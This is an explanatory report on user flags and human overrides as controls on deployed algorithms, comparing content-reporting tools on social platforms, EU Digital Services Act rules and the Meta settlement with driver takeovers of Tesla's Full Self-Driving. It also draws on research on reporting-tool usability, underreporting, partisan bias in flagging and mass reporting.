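# User Feedback as a Control on Deployed Algorithms: Content Flagging and Human Override in Automated Vehicles

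## What flags and overrides are and how they act on an algorithm

People who use an automated system can often correct it through feedback, which serves as a control on the algorithm after its maker has released it. Flags and overrides are two forms of this feedback. A user who flags (or reports) something notifies the operator, the company that runs the system, that a piece of content or the system's behaviour is wrong. For example, software and paid moderators determine which posts stay up on content platforms such as YouTube and Facebook, and users can report posts they object to. An override is a human action that replaces or stops what the automated system is doing at that moment, as when a driver takes back the wheel of a car that steers and brakes by itself for part of a trip.

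### A threatening comment and a missed car

Suppose a user threatens a named woman in a comment under a video. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, draws on talks with six companies to describe what usually happens next. Automated systems compare the comment with databases of known violating material, find no match and publish it, typically within seconds. A reader sees the threat, opens a menu, picks the rule she thinks it breaks and sends a report, which joins a queue. In the meantime, the comment may stay online, perhaps in a less prominent place. A moderator eventually reads it and either removes it or leaves it up. The comment's author can normally appeal against a removal.

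Suppose a driver is on a motorway with the sun low ahead, in a car whose software is steering and controlling the speed. The vehicle in front slows down and the software does not register it. The driver sees the brake lights and presses the brake pedal, which on a Tesla ends the automated driving and slows the car. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), knows of similar failures in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving software never detected a vehicle ahead or lost track of it, according to the CarComplaints.com article *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

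In both stories, a system acts, a person notices something wrong and signals, someone or something decides what to do, and the system changes. The big difference is who decides. The driver makes the decision herself when she overrides the car, and the engineers built it to obey without anyone else's permission. In SAE's table of roles, which Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces, a system of this type "disengages immediately upon driver request". The reader who flags a comment is only making a request, which the site's operator may refuse. *What is a flag for?* (Crawford and Gillespie, 2014), an essay by two media scholars on reporting tools, points out that the site "is not obligated to honor the flags it does receive".

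A moderator's review makes the reader who flagged a comment wait, but it also protects the comment's author if that reader is mistaken or malicious. A car gives no such protection against a mistaken driver. In July 2026, US crash investigators confirmed that a driver had overridden Full Self-Driving in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). This does not by itself establish that the software would have avoided the crash. Tesla has since begun to give the software some authority over the driver. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving* describes a version that can take the steering from a person who is driving manually when a collision is imminent and automatic braking may not be enough.

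The effects described so far are immediate changes to the case at hand, such as removing a comment or slowing a car. Feedback can also change the system's future behaviour through retraining, a software update or a new rule. Either effect can occur without the other. After the driver has braked, the next car with the same software will have the same weakness in the same glare unless the manufacturer collects data on the episode, works out what went wrong and changes the code. The driver therefore depends on the operator for the later effect just as much as the reader who flags a comment does.

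The immediate and later effects of user complaints can differ widely, as a well-known case on Twitter shows. In July 2013 Caroline Criado-Perez, who had persuaded the Bank of England to put Jane Austen on a banknote, received a flood of rape threats. She complained to Twitter and said that its complaint mechanism was inadequate for abuse on that scale. The immediate effect was poor, because Twitter suspended anonymous accounts but the people behind them came back under new names. The later effect was considerable, since Twitter introduced a flag for individual tweets and put more staff on reports. By Crawford and Gillespie's account, those changes took a petition with more than 120,000 signatures and pressure from members of Parliament.

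Platforms offer something close to an override by letting a user block another account, which hides its posts from her at once and needs nobody's approval. But the block changes only her own view, as the legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet observed in a 2015 review of the essay for Jotwell. It is therefore more limited than a driver's braking, which slows the whole car, because a threat or a slander remains visible to everyone else.

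### Errors, precision and detection rate

Readers and drivers make two kinds of error. A false positive is an alarm about something that was fine, as when a reader reports a rude but permitted joke or a driver brakes for a shadow. A false negative is a fault that raises no alarm, as when nobody reports a threat or a driver fails to notice that the car is not slowing. Moderators and detection software make the same errors when they remove a harmless post or leave up one that breaks the rules.

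Two fractions measure how accurate and complete a set of reports is. Precision is the share of reported items that really break the rules or show a fault. The detection rate is the share of all violations or faults that someone reports.

Suppose a site has 10,000 comments, 100 of which are threats, and users report 80 comments, 40 of which are threats. Precision is 40/80, or 50%, and the detection rate is 40/100, or 40%. The site then makes its report button more prominent, and users report 300 comments, including 75 threats. The detection rate rises to 75%, but precision falls to 25%. Moderators now have to read nearly four times as many comments to find nearly twice as many threats. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the cost of their time and how much harm an unreported threat does.

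A platform can estimate the precision of flags by checking the items that users reported. The detection rate is harder to estimate because the platform must also count the violations that nobody reported, which requires a sample drawn from everything on the site. For overrides, precision is hard to measure too. Once the driver has braked, nobody can observe what the car would have done without her, so an engineer has to reconstruct it to judge whether she needed to brake.

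The errors also differ in how much harm they do. Braking needlessly usually delays a driver only a little, though it can be dangerous if someone is following closely. Missing a hazard can kill, so a driver does well to act on weak evidence. When a platform acts on a mistaken flag, it silences a person who did nothing wrong. According to Ofcom, if reported posts stay up until a moderator sees them, the platform removes fewer harmless posts by mistake, but violating posts stay up longer and more people view them.

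### Who is responsible in an automated car

The driver's override matters more for some types of automation than for others. The usual terms for these types come from the engineering association SAE International, whose *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere). Most arguments about human control concern Levels 2, 3 and 4. SAE's chart for the public, which the public-education campaign PAVE reprinted as *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), lists what the person in the driver's seat has to do at each level. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* assigns responsibility for the driving.

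| Level | What the system does while engaged | What the person must do | Who is responsible for the driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervise constantly; steer, brake or accelerate as safety requires | The driver, fully |
| 3 | Handles all of the driving under limited conditions | Remain available and drive when the system asks | The system drives; the driver must take over on request |
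| 4 | Handles all of the driving within set conditions, with no need of a driver | Nothing; occupants ride as passengers | The system, within its service area |

Responsibility here means responsibility for the task, which is separate from who pays after a crash. NHTSA lists liability and insurance among the questions policymakers are still working on.

A level applies to the feature in use rather than to the car, so one car can offer features at different levels on a single trip. It also describes the role that the designers intend for the person, even if the person doesn't perform it. iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the joint international edition of SAE's text, gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on but still has the role of driver. Inattention does not raise a feature's level,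 though it is a large problem for Level 2 in particular.

At Level 2 the override is part of the design. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's owner's manual, tells the driver "You are driving Model S at all times" and warns that in rare cases the software may not slow or stop properly for a stop sign or traffic light. The driver can end the automated driving with the brake, a button on the steering wheel or the wheel itself. When the driver resumes control in any of these ways, it is called a takeover. "Disengagement" is a broader term for any end to automated driving during a trip, whether the system or a person ended it. On a Tesla, an opened door, an unbuckled seat belt or an obscured camera also ends automated driving. A count of disengagements therefore mixes drivers' judgements about the software with events unrelated to its driving.

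At Level 3 the car signals the person instead, by issuing a takeover request that the person has to respond to. The joint standard provides that the system can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request, while the person gets ready to drive. At Level 4 the system must be able to deal with its own failures, for instance by switching on the hazard lights and parking on the shoulder. Designers may even prevent occupants from taking over, to reduce the risk of a crash.

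Someone who dislikes how a car is driving but cannot take over is in roughly the same position as the reader of the threatening comment. She can ask the company or a regulator to act. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition, with links to three videos, alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the posted speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles and records no crashes or injuries in connection with the complaint. The petition is a flag about driving and had no immediate effect. The agency opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant or deny it.

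### How little a flag conveys

The reader who reported the comment may have known who the woman was, what the commenter had written to her before and how seriously people around her took it, but almost none of this reaches the moderator. Crawford and Gillespie describe the flag as "a thin form of communication". On Vine, a short-video service of the time, users reported a video with a single click and could neither give a reason nor withdraw the report. YouTube had menus, submenus and a 500-character text box, but users had to choose from YouTube's own categories. Neither service let users dispute the rule itself or mark a video as disturbing but worth keeping. It is even harder to interpret why people do not flag. Some approve of what they saw, some were offended but did not bother to report it, and some think the site should not remove anything, but the platform has only the number of views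 to go on.

Crawford and Gillespie suspect that the vagueness of flags suits the platforms. Flags supply unpaid labour that a very large site may be unable to do without, and they help it justify its decisions. A platform can present the removal of a contested post as the wish of its community, or explain the complaints away if it would rather keep the post. Facebook removed a picture of two men kissing, a still from the British soap *EastEnders*, after several users flagged it as graphic sexual content, then restored it and apologised following a public controversy. YouTube kept the heavily flagged footage of Neda, an Iranian woman shot during the protests of 2009, because it considered the footage newsworthy, although it was graphic enough to break the site's rules on violence. In both cases the company decided how to act on users' complaints. Tushnet adds that a report lets the platform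 treat the user who flagged the post as responsible for its deletion.

The essay is limited as evidence because it draws on interfaces, published controversies and some informal tests of reporting tools, and does not measure how often platforms refuse flags. One of its premises is also out of date. When it was written, YouTube said publicly that it reviewed only content that users had flagged. In the first quarter of 2023, automated tools were the first to detect 93.7% of the videos YouTube removed, according to figures Ofcom cites from the company's transparency report. This makes it much harder to present removals in general as the community's wish. The essay's points about the thinness of flags and the operator's freedom to refuse them do not depend on that premise.

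As a remedy, the essay proposes an open "backstage" where users could argue about a contested item and later users could read the argument, somewhat as on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Tushnet is doubtful, arguing that people perform when others are watching and that endless procedure may drive away everyone but a small and unrepresentative group.

An override conveys less about the user's reason than a choice from any of these menus. In its manual, Tesla invites drivers to override whenever they are "uncomfortable or uncertain" about what the car is going to do, so a driver may brake because of a near-collision or just because she is nervous. The reason hardly matters for slowing the car, but it matters when an engineer has to judge whether the episode reveals a fault and belongs in the retraining data.

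### Four conditions for control

User feedback can control an algorithm only if the user can see the fault, the user has time to act, the receiver understands the signal, and the operator responds. An override needs only the first two conditions for its immediate effect, because the car's designers decided in advance how the car would respond. Its later effect requires all four, as do both the immediate and later effects of a flag.

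Users can easily miss the errors they would need to flag or override. A reader can report a threat on her screen, but not the wrongful removal of a post she never saw. Similarly, a motorway driver can see the car ahead but cannot see that the software has missed it. The car's display is a poor guide to what the software has detected, because Tesla warns that it may not show everything the software takes into account. Tesla also has a system that is meant to warn the driver when fog or glare degrades the cameras' view, but NHTSA has evidence that this system can fail to detect the problem, and has found crashes in which drivers got no timely warning.

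A driver who cannot see the fault directly has to infer it from the car's failure to slow down, and by then she has lost some of the time she had to brake. Flags act more slowly, since a moderator may review a comment minutes or hours after a person or an automated system detects it. If the comment is a threat, its target may have already read it, but removing it may still keep more people from seeing it.

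Flags can be hard to interpret. Flickr, the photo site, had users rate their own pictures as safe, moderate or restricted, and phrased every complaint as a disagreement with the rating. A user who thought a photo should not be on the site at all had no way to say so. Even when the wording is adequate, the motive can be unclear. Crawford and Gillespie list flags that people sent as pranks, in feuds between competitors or as part of a bullying campaign, and note that it is often impossible to tell these apart.

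Users have less power over the operator's response than over any other condition, and even a regulator may need years to get one. In October 2024, four crash reports led NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility. About a year and a half later, the agency moved to an engineering analysis, even though Tesla had in the meantime updated the system that detects poor visibility. This step means the agency has found enough to suggest that the safety problem may be real and significant, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. The inquiry now covers more than 3.2 million vehicles.

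## Designing a reporting tool that people can use

To report a threat in a comment, a reader has to find the report button, choose a reason, perhaps add an explanation or her name, and submit the form. She might not hear what the platform decided. REPHRAIN's *UseCRT*, the web page of a British research project on reporting tools, cites a nationally representative survey in which 69% of respondents thought platforms should make it easier to report harmful content.

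The losses at each step compound. Suppose 1,000 people set out to report a comment, 60% of them find the button, 70% of those finish the form, and 50% of those choose the right reason. Then 600 people find the button, 420 submit a report and 210 submit one with the right reason, so 21% of attempts produce a usable report. The platform can count the 420 reports, but it may have no record of the 400 people who never found the button. If it looks only at the reports it receives, half of which are usable, it will blame the list of reasons. Yet if 90% of people found the button, usable reports would rise from 210 to 315 with no change to the list.

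### Finding the button

In *Available but Not Usable*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) watched 11 teenagers aged 14 to 17 try to use the privacy and safety controls of TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube. One of the six tasks was to report a piece of content. In November 2025, each teenager worked through tasks on two platforms they used regularly, sharing a phone screen over Zoom and thinking aloud. The researcher helped only when a participant asked for a hint or got stuck. Two of the researchers had already worked out the shortest route to each control from the app's home screen.

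| Platform | Where the report option is | Clicks on the shortest route | Clicks the teenagers needed: average (range) | Attempts finished without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Behind a long press on the content | 6 | 7.2 (4–11) | 4 of 6 |
| Instagram | In a three-dot menu | 5 | 6.1 (3–11) | 5 of 7 |
| Snapchat | Behind a long press on the content | 5 | 11.3 (5–24) | 2 of 3 |
| YouTube | In a three-dot menu | 4 | 9.5 (4–15) | 3 of 4 |

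Some attempts took fewer clicks than the shortest route because they began wherever the previous task had ended. The teenagers finished 14 of 20 attempts unaided and five with help, and failed to finish one. In the other six attempts, they had trouble getting to the report option. One participant spent almost 11 minutes on YouTube after first opening a form for general feedback. Another searched Snapchat's friends list and needed 24 clicks. The participant who never finished had opened the right menu on Instagram, but it contained no report option. Those who reached the option generally found the remaining screens easier to follow.

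Twenty attempts are too few to estimate how often people fail, but they show where people get lost. The researchers had also told the teenagers to report something, so they knew the option must exist and had a reason to keep looking. A user who has just read something upsetting may give up sooner.

Professional designers had the same complaint as the teenagers. *Prototyping Compliance* (Sekwenz, Simons and Wundsam, 2025) describes a 90-minute workshop in which nine designers examined screens modelled on Facebook's. They played either a worried father or a lawyer at a trusted flagger (an organisation whose notices EU platforms must handle with priority), and their simulated tasks were to report an illegal product and a piece of hate speech. Several called the report option "hidden" or "buried", especially on a phone.

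A visible icon on every post would make the report form easier to find, but it would take up space and probably attract more careless reports, which lowers precision. An option with fewer drawbacks is to let people reach the form in more than one way. One teenager opened Snapchat's form through the three-dot menu instead of the long press, and another noticed that YouTube accepts both. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (Zhang, Montague and Jhaver, 2023) also recommends that new platforms copy the icons and positions that people know from older ones. Several interviewees in that study said that report buttons were easy to find, but the study recruited only people who had flagged something in the past month and so presumably missed those who couldn't find the button.

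### Choosing a reason

Zhang and colleagues interviewed 25 social media users, most of them from marginalised groups, about why they flag and what they think happens next. Most interviewees had decided by their own conscience that a post was wrong before they opened the flagging menu, and few had consulted the platform's rules. More than half thought that every user has a duty to flag, and some compared it to picking up litter. Others flagged because friends asked them to, in one case perhaps without looking at the post.

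People who flag in this way have already made a judgement when they turn to the list of reasons. They look for the closest category, and may not know how the platform will interpret it. One interviewee wondered how a platform distinguishes teasing from harassment.

A short list of reasons makes it quicker for users to classify what they are reporting. One interviewee wanted a single button with an optional comment, and would have left the classification to software. A long list takes more effort to use, but it gives the platform more information, so it can send reports of threats and counterfeit handbags to different reviewers. A teenager in Dong and colleagues' study paused at the number of reasons on Instagram. YouTube asked another teenager for a category, a subcategory, a timestamp and a written description.

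Designers can compromise by showing a few broad reasons first, then narrower ones after the user picks a broad one. They can also put examples next to each reason, although Zhang and colleagues warn that people who want to evade the rules could learn from them. None of these studies gave the same post to two groups with different menus, so they cannot establish which menu length produces the most correct reports.

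### House rules or the law

Users in the European Union can also choose whether to report a post as a breach of the platform's own rules or as illegal. The two categories overlap, but a platform may ban lawful content, such as nudity, and a member state's law may prohibit content that the platform's rules do not mention.

Sekwenz, Wagner and Parkin (2025), in *It is unfair, and it would be unwise to expect the user*, asked specialists how well people could cope with choosing between reporting a post as illegal and reporting it under the platform's own rules. In 12 interviews with regulators, lawyers and staff of organisations that represent users, they presented a map of Facebook's and TikTok's reporting screens from May 2024. The specialists found it easier to report under the platform's rules. They did not think ordinary users should have to know the law, and a legal officer at one of the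 regulators said that even lawyers struggle to decide whether some posts are criminal. None of the specialists, including the regulators, had known that Facebook used different forms for illegal content in France, Germany and Austria than elsewhere in the EU.

Reporting content as illegal is harder than reporting it under a platform's house rules, but it has legal force. Platforms are normally exempt from liability for what their users post. A valid notice can give a platform "actual knowledge" of illegal content, and the platform may lose the exemption if it then fails to act. Some of the specialists believed that platforms prefer house-rules reports, and two pointed out that platforms' own figures show fewer reports of illegal content than of rule-breaking. The difficulty of the legal route could explain those figures, but people may also see more rule-breaking than illegal content.

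A platform could spare users the choice by offering one form and checking every report against both the law and its own rules. The user would then depend on the platform to recognise her report as a legal notice. Two separate forms make it clear which rights she has, but she has to choose the correct form. The interviews included no ordinary users, so they are better evidence about the law than about how such users behave.

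### Adding detail and a name

Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires an easily accessible and user-friendly tool for reporting illegal content. According to the Act's preamble, the tool should be close to the content, be at least as easy to find and use as the tool for reporting violations of the platform's own rules, and let users report several items in one notice.

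The tool must make it possible to submit a notice with four elements:

- an explanation of why the user thinks the content is illegal
- its exact location, such as a web address
- the user's name and email address, except when the notice concerns sexual offences against children
- a statement that she believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete.

The first element takes the most effort from users. The designers in the workshop objected that some forms called for the user to cite a specific statute, and that categories such as "hate crime" were not explained. One said the system seemed to be "talking to a lawyer, not a person who's just been harmed". But one regulator told Sekwenz and colleagues that users often leave out the information needed to judge a case.

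In the example from the start of the section, 70% of those who found the button finished the form, and half of the finished reports were usable. If a compulsory explanation made every finished report usable, the platform would receive more usable reports as long as more than 35% still finished the form. An explanation will rarely work that well, so the real threshold is higher. An optional text box, which Zhang and colleagues suggest, avoids most of the drop in finished forms but leaves some reports with as little detail as before. A platform can also fill in whatever it already knows, such as the address of the post.

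Several specialists expected that asking for a name and email address would keep some people from reporting, and one mentioned that the other side's lawyer might demand that the reporter appear in court. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees got abusive private messages after publicly objecting to a post and then flagging it. The Act's preamble provides that reporting tools should allow people to identify themselves but not require it.

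Named reports have advantages too, because the platform can ask questions, reply, and give less weight to someone who has made false reports before. It sometimes has to know who is complaining, for example when a person claims that an account is impersonating her. Much of the conflict between named and anonymous reporting disappears if the platform knows the reporter's name but hides it from the person she reported. This does not help someone who distrusts the platform itself, such as the interviewee who feared that people with bad intentions might take jobs as moderators.

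A few interviewees wanted flags to be public instead of anonymous because they thought this would put pressure on platforms to act. A public count of reports would apply some of that pressure without revealing names, though it could also encourage people to join in reporting a post they haven't read.

### Submitting and hearing back

After a user submits a report, the screen should show whether it went through. The teenagers got very different signals. Two of them reported something on Snapchat and were surprised that it stayed on the screen, because blocking an account had made its content disappear. On YouTube, a video disappeared for one participant, but another still saw the content and did not know whether the report had gone through. Instagram asked in a separate step whether the user still wanted to see the post.

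Hiding the post at once gives the reporter some relief, but it can mislead her about what the platform has done. Three of the adults in Zhang and colleagues' study assumed that a platform had removed content because it no longer appeared in their own feeds. A message that the post is hidden only from her and is awaiting review would prevent this mistake.

The interviewees also had conflicting ideas about how flagged posts were reviewed. Some thought software made every decision, some thought people did, and one thought people only checked the software's decisions because there was too much content to do more. Such guesses affect how people behave. One man "liked" offensive posts after flagging them because he thought this would make them go viral, attract more flags and get reviewed faster. If he was right that the posts would go viral, he was helping to spread content he wanted removed.

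Article 16 requires platforms to answer legal notices. If the notice includes contact details, the platform must confirm receipt without undue delay. It must decide in a timely, diligent, objective and non-arbitrary way, and tell the person its decision and how to contest it. It must also disclose whether it used automated tools to process the notice or reach the decision. The article sets no fixed deadline, unlike the US Take It Down Act, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent.

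The platforms interviewees used differed widely in what they told people after a house-rules report. YouTube thanked them and told them nothing more. Facebook had an inbox where users could check on past reports, but one interviewee disliked having to visit a separate page and wanted an ordinary notification. Interviewees said they would prefer something like parcel tracking, with a confirmation, the current stage of the review and the final decision.

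People who got no response, or a promise the platform did not keep, said they had become less willing to flag. These are self-reports, and no experiment in these studies tested whether better feedback leads to more reports or more accurate ones. The content of the feedback may matter too. Sekwenz and colleagues compare flagging to reporting phishing emails, where people who hear back only when they were right may start to doubt their judgement and report less. By that reasoning, a platform should also respond to the reports it rejects and explain why it rejected them.

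### The European Commission's case against Meta

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has applied these requirements to Facebook and Instagram. It opened proceedings against their owner, Meta, in April 2024. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that neither service gave users simple ways to report illegal content or effective ways to challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta could contest these findings.

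The Commission objected to unnecessary steps and apparent "dark patterns", designs that mislead users or steer them away from what they want to do. It thought these could be "confusing and dissuading", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*. Politis' *Commission Warns Of Possible DSA Sanctions After Findings On Meta And TikTok* adds that the exemption from liability could also be lost.

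Meta denied breaking the law. A spokesperson quoted in Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană acuză platformele Facebook și Instagram că au încălcat legislația UE* said the company had changed its reporting options and appeals process since the Act took effect, and was confident that these changes met the legal requirements.

The dispute over these tools ended in a settlement on 30 November 2026, when the Commission made Meta's commitments legally binding. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* lists the commitments. Users will reach the tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks instead of 11 to 20. They will choose from common categories such as fraud instead of writing a legal explanation, and Meta will fill in the web address and the name of anyone who is signed in. The company will also separate reports of illegal content from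 reports under its own rules and remove "emotionally manipulative language", including the advice to consult a lawyer first.

Meta thereby avoids a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier*. It has four months, until about the end of March 2027, to make the changes. News reports differ on whether the Commission has formally closed the case. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* says the Commission will close the relevant proceedings once Meta has carried out its commitments, whereas The Brussels Times says it has already adopted two closing decisions.

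The old legal route looks long. Dong and colleagues needed only five clicks to report a post through Instagram's ordinary menu, although they may have counted differently from the Commission. But people can still fail to find a tool that takes few clicks to reach. The teenagers got lost on routes of four to six clicks because they did not recognise where to start. To find out whether the redesign works, Meta or the Commission would have to measure how many people look for the tool, how many finish the form and how many of their notices a moderator can use.

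The Commission has also criticised more specific problems with Meta's tools. Its preliminary findings in April 2026 were that the tool for reporting users under 13 took up to seven clicks to reach, did not fill in any information and frequently led to no follow-up, according to The Paypers' *EU finds Meta in breach of DSA over minor access failures*. On 3 December 2026, three days after it accepted the commitments, the Commission accused Meta of giving users inadequate tools to flag scam advertisements. It wants Meta to make it easy to report them in bulk, according to *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026). Meta can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

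## Who reports, what goes unreported and how reports are abused

Reports would be an imperfect measure of what is wrong on a platform even if every user could find the report button. Most people who see something harmful do not report it. Those who do are somewhat quicker to report an attack on their own side than the same attack on their opponents. Some users also try to silence authors by reporting posts that break no rule. A platform that relies on this measure has to allow for missing, biased and hostile reports, each of which distorts it differently.

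### Missing reports

Reporting rates vary widely with the survey question. In *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, Enock, Margetts and Bright (2026) cite a UK survey in which 86% of social media users knew that they could report content, and 60% of those who knew, or about half of all users, had done so at least once. They also cite Ofcom's finding that in 2023 only 20% of UK internet users had reported the last harmful item they came across.

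The figures differ partly because one covers years of use and the other a single occasion. Someone who reports one harmful item in five, at random, has a 67% chance of having reported something after five items and an 89% chance after ten. Many people see that much within a few months. In the survey behind Ofcom's *Experiences of hateful content* (2026), 58% of adult internet users said they saw online hate every week. Some people probably report often and many never do, because if all of these users reported a fifth of the hate they saw, nearly all of them would have reported something by now. This comparison is rough because the surveys covered different samples and kinds of harm.

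In Ofcom's *Online Nations Report 2025* (2025), 35% of adults who had met a potential harm in the previous four weeks said they reported or flagged it. This more recent figure may not really be higher than the earlier one, because it may be a share of only the 60% who took some action, which would make it 21% of everyone asked. The follow-up results on what became of the reports fit that reading, since they cover only 861 people, about a fifth of the 4,482 whom Ofcom asked what they did.

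Children report even less. In the survey for Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report* (2026), 87% of 11- to 17-year-olds knew about reporting tools, but only 12% of those who had seen harmful content reported the item they were asked about. The rate was 11% before July 2025, when new UK rules began to require better reporting tools for children, according to Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025). Yet 83% of parents have talked to their child about reporting, according to Internet Matters' *Understanding and improving how children report online harm* (2025).

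Ofcom found that children's most common reason for not reporting was that they didn't know how to, which 27% mentioned. Of the adults who scrolled past or did nothing, 47% did not think the content was serious enough, 21% thought that acting would make no difference, and 10% did not know what to do or whom to tell. Those who thought it would make no difference had some grounds for their view, since 52% of the adults who did report told Ofcom that nothing had happened yet, and 19% said the platform had removed the content.

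Some of these missing reports don't matter, because a post that a user considers unimportant may not break any rule. The share of posts detected can also differ from the survey's 20% reporting rate, which counts people, because a post needs only one person to report it. If ten people see a threat and each has an independent 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 89%. A threat in a private message has only one likely reporter, so its chance stays at 20%. The chance may be lower still in a closed group whose members all approve of the threat, however many of them read it.

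### Reporting for one's own side

Enock and colleagues tested whether people judge abuse of their own side and abuse of their opponents by the same standard. They ran five experiments and registered their methods and analysis plans before collecting the data. Each experiment began with 340 people in the United States, about half from each side of a dispute, and 310 to 320 remained after attention checks. *Royal Society Open Science* accepted the paper in June 2026.

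Participants read a short news story and scrolled through mock comments, each with a flag icon below it. Twenty-four comments were abusive, with threats, slurs and comparisons to vermin. Another 24 were mild criticism, for example that a party's supporters "aren't living in the real world", and five were neutral. The researchers adapted the abuse from real posts and changed little except the target, so one participant might read a threat against Democrats and another the same threat against Republicans. They asked participants to flag whatever they found offensive and would normally want to report.

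In four of the experiments, each participant saw comments about only one side. The last experiment reused the abortion dispute but put comments about both sides in the same feed.

| Dispute | Abuse of own side flagged | Abuse of other side flagged | Criticism of own side flagged | Criticism of other side flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 50.5% | 43.8% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Vaccination | 55.3% | 49.4% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
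| Climate change | 56.5% | 48.6% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Abortion, one side per feed | 65.4% | 53.7% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Abortion, both sides in one feed | 60.4% | 56.6% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

Participants flagged between 47% and 60% of the abuse overall and less than 4% of the criticism, so they could tell the two apart. But in every experiment they were more likely to flag abuse aimed at their own side, by 7% to 22%, or 4 to 12 percentage points. The abstract gives larger figures, 17% to 63%, because it compares odds. In the first abortion experiment, participants flagged 65.4% of the abuse aimed at their own side and 53.7% of the abuse aimed at the other. Those are odds of 1.89 and 1.16, and the first is 63% higher than the second.

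The bias followed no consistent left–right pattern. Republicans flagged 54.9% of abuse against Republicans and 41.8% of abuse against Democrats, while Democrats flagged both at nearly the same rate. In the climate experiment, believers and non-believers both favoured their own side. When both sides of the abortion dispute appeared in one feed, supporters of abortion rights were biased when flagging abuse, and opponents were biased when flagging criticism. The researchers could not explain these differences.

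The gap for abuse was also much smaller in that mixed feed, at 3.8 points compared with 11.7 when each participant saw only one side. Enock and colleagues suggest that people become more even-handed when they see both sides being abused. If so, professional moderators, who see abuse of every kind of target, may be less biased than ordinary users. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because it rests on a comparison of two separate experiments that were not designed to test it.

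A mock feed cannot show how often people flag in everyday life. These participants had just read instructions for flagging, were earning money for the task, and faced a feed in which almost half the comments were abusive. These conditions may explain why they flagged about half of the abuse, whereas only a fifth of UK internet users had reported the last harmful item they saw. The feed also had no usernames, likes or pictures, and flagging a comment had no consequences for its author. Partisans might be more biased if they could get a real opponent suspended, or less biased if they were scrolling too fast to notice whom a comment attacked. The evidence is stronger for the bias than for any overall flagging rate, because the matched comments differed only in their targets.

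### Who the reporters are

Reports can also be one-sided because the people who file them differ from the general public. Quint et al. (2026), in *Bystanders and Reporters*, surveyed 699 people who had reported potentially illegal content to REspect!, the organisation that became Germany's first trusted flagger. The study compared them with 1,353 people chosen to resemble the German public. The reporters were more often men than women, highly educated and far more politically active. 84% had signed a petition in the past year and half had attended a protest. They were also much further to the left, although the two surveys worded the political scale differently.

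Only 18% of these reporters had reported an attack on themselves, while 39% had reported content aimed at a group they did not belong to. Asked why they report, 35% named civic duty and 19% named advocacy for a cause. These results do not rule out the bias found in Enock and colleagues' experiments, because people can take sides on behalf of groups they do not belong to. The survey does not show whether these reporters would have been as quick to report an attack on a conservative.

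A left-leaning group's reports could all be accurate and still leave gaps, because its members may rarely see some kinds of abuse or may care less about them. The gaps could be larger if a few people file most of the reports. Quint et al. found that a small number of frequent reporters, whose politics were more alike, accounted for a disproportionate share of reports.

People who use a platform's own report button may not have the same profile as these respondents. Only about 5% of people in Germany report content through outside organisations, while 34% have reported something directly to a platform. Many respondents had gone to REspect! because they thought platforms did nothing. The survey was also voluntary, so it probably attracted the most committed reporters.

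Etienne and Çelebi (2023), in *Listen to What They Say*, used Facebook's internal data to study 8,975 items that users in France, the UK and the US had reported as false news on Facebook or Instagram in June 2020. Fact-checkers had confirmed that 7% were false. Another 35% contained a claim that might deserve checking, and 20% seemed to break a different rule, such as the ban on scams. About 34% were probably irrelevant to moderators.

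The precision of these reports is therefore 7% if only confirmed false news counts as correct, and about 62% if any report a moderator could use for some purpose counts. The 62% is probably too high, because the researchers gave reporters the benefit of the doubt whenever a post contained a disputable claim. Fact-checkers had not reviewed every item, so the 7% is probably too low.

Some users seem to have reported posts simply because they disliked them. In the US Facebook sample, 22% of the items were opinions or similar material. Others were pictures of couples or selfies at the gym, which Etienne and Çelebi suspect people reported out of jealousy. They inferred these motives from the posts, without interviewing the people who reported them. Still, the reports of opinions fit with earlier research, cited by Enock and colleagues, in which people were more likely to report statements as false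 when they disagreed with them politically, even if the statements were accurate.

### Mass reporting

In mass reporting, people coordinate their flags to get an account or post removed whatever its merits, whereas a user who reports an opinion she dislikes acts alone. Mass reporting often grows out of a quarrel, such as a political dispute or a feud between two online communities. Someone with an audience presents the target as deserving punishment, and followers join in out of loyalty or anger. Some may never have seen the post, and others may sincerely believe that it breaks the rules because they have heard only an opponent's description of it.

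When many people report a post because one person asked them to, the platform receives what look like separate judgements. These reports add little to that person's opinion, whereas a hundred people who do not know each other and each decide that a post is a threat provide strong evidence. If the person who asked for the reports did not care whether the post broke a rule, the reports are almost no evidence that it did. A platform that removes or hides posts after a certain number of reports would be especially easy to exploit.

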